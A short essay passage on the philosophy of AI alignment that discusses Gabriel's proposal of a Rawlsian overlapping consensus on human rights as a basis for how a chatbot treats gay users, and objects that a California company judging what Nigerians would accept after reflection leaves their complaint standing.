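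Gabriel's remaining proposal is to look for an overlapping consensus, another of Rawls's ideas, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. He suggests human rights as a possible starting point. A Catholic may support respect for gay people because it is in the Catechism, and an atheist because she sees nothing wrong with being gay. Both could agree that a chatbot should give accurate legal warnings, treat gay users with respect and refuse to help anyone hunt them down, even if they still disagree about whether homosexuality is wrong.

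Such a consensus would leave the moral question open and would not be unanimous. Nigerians who want a criminal law against homosexuality would presumably see a refusal to help the police as taking the other side. Gabriel's test is whether people could accept a principle after reflection, so their present opposition doesn't automatically rule out the principle. But somebody has to judge what they would accept, and if a company in California does that without asking them, their original complaint still applies.
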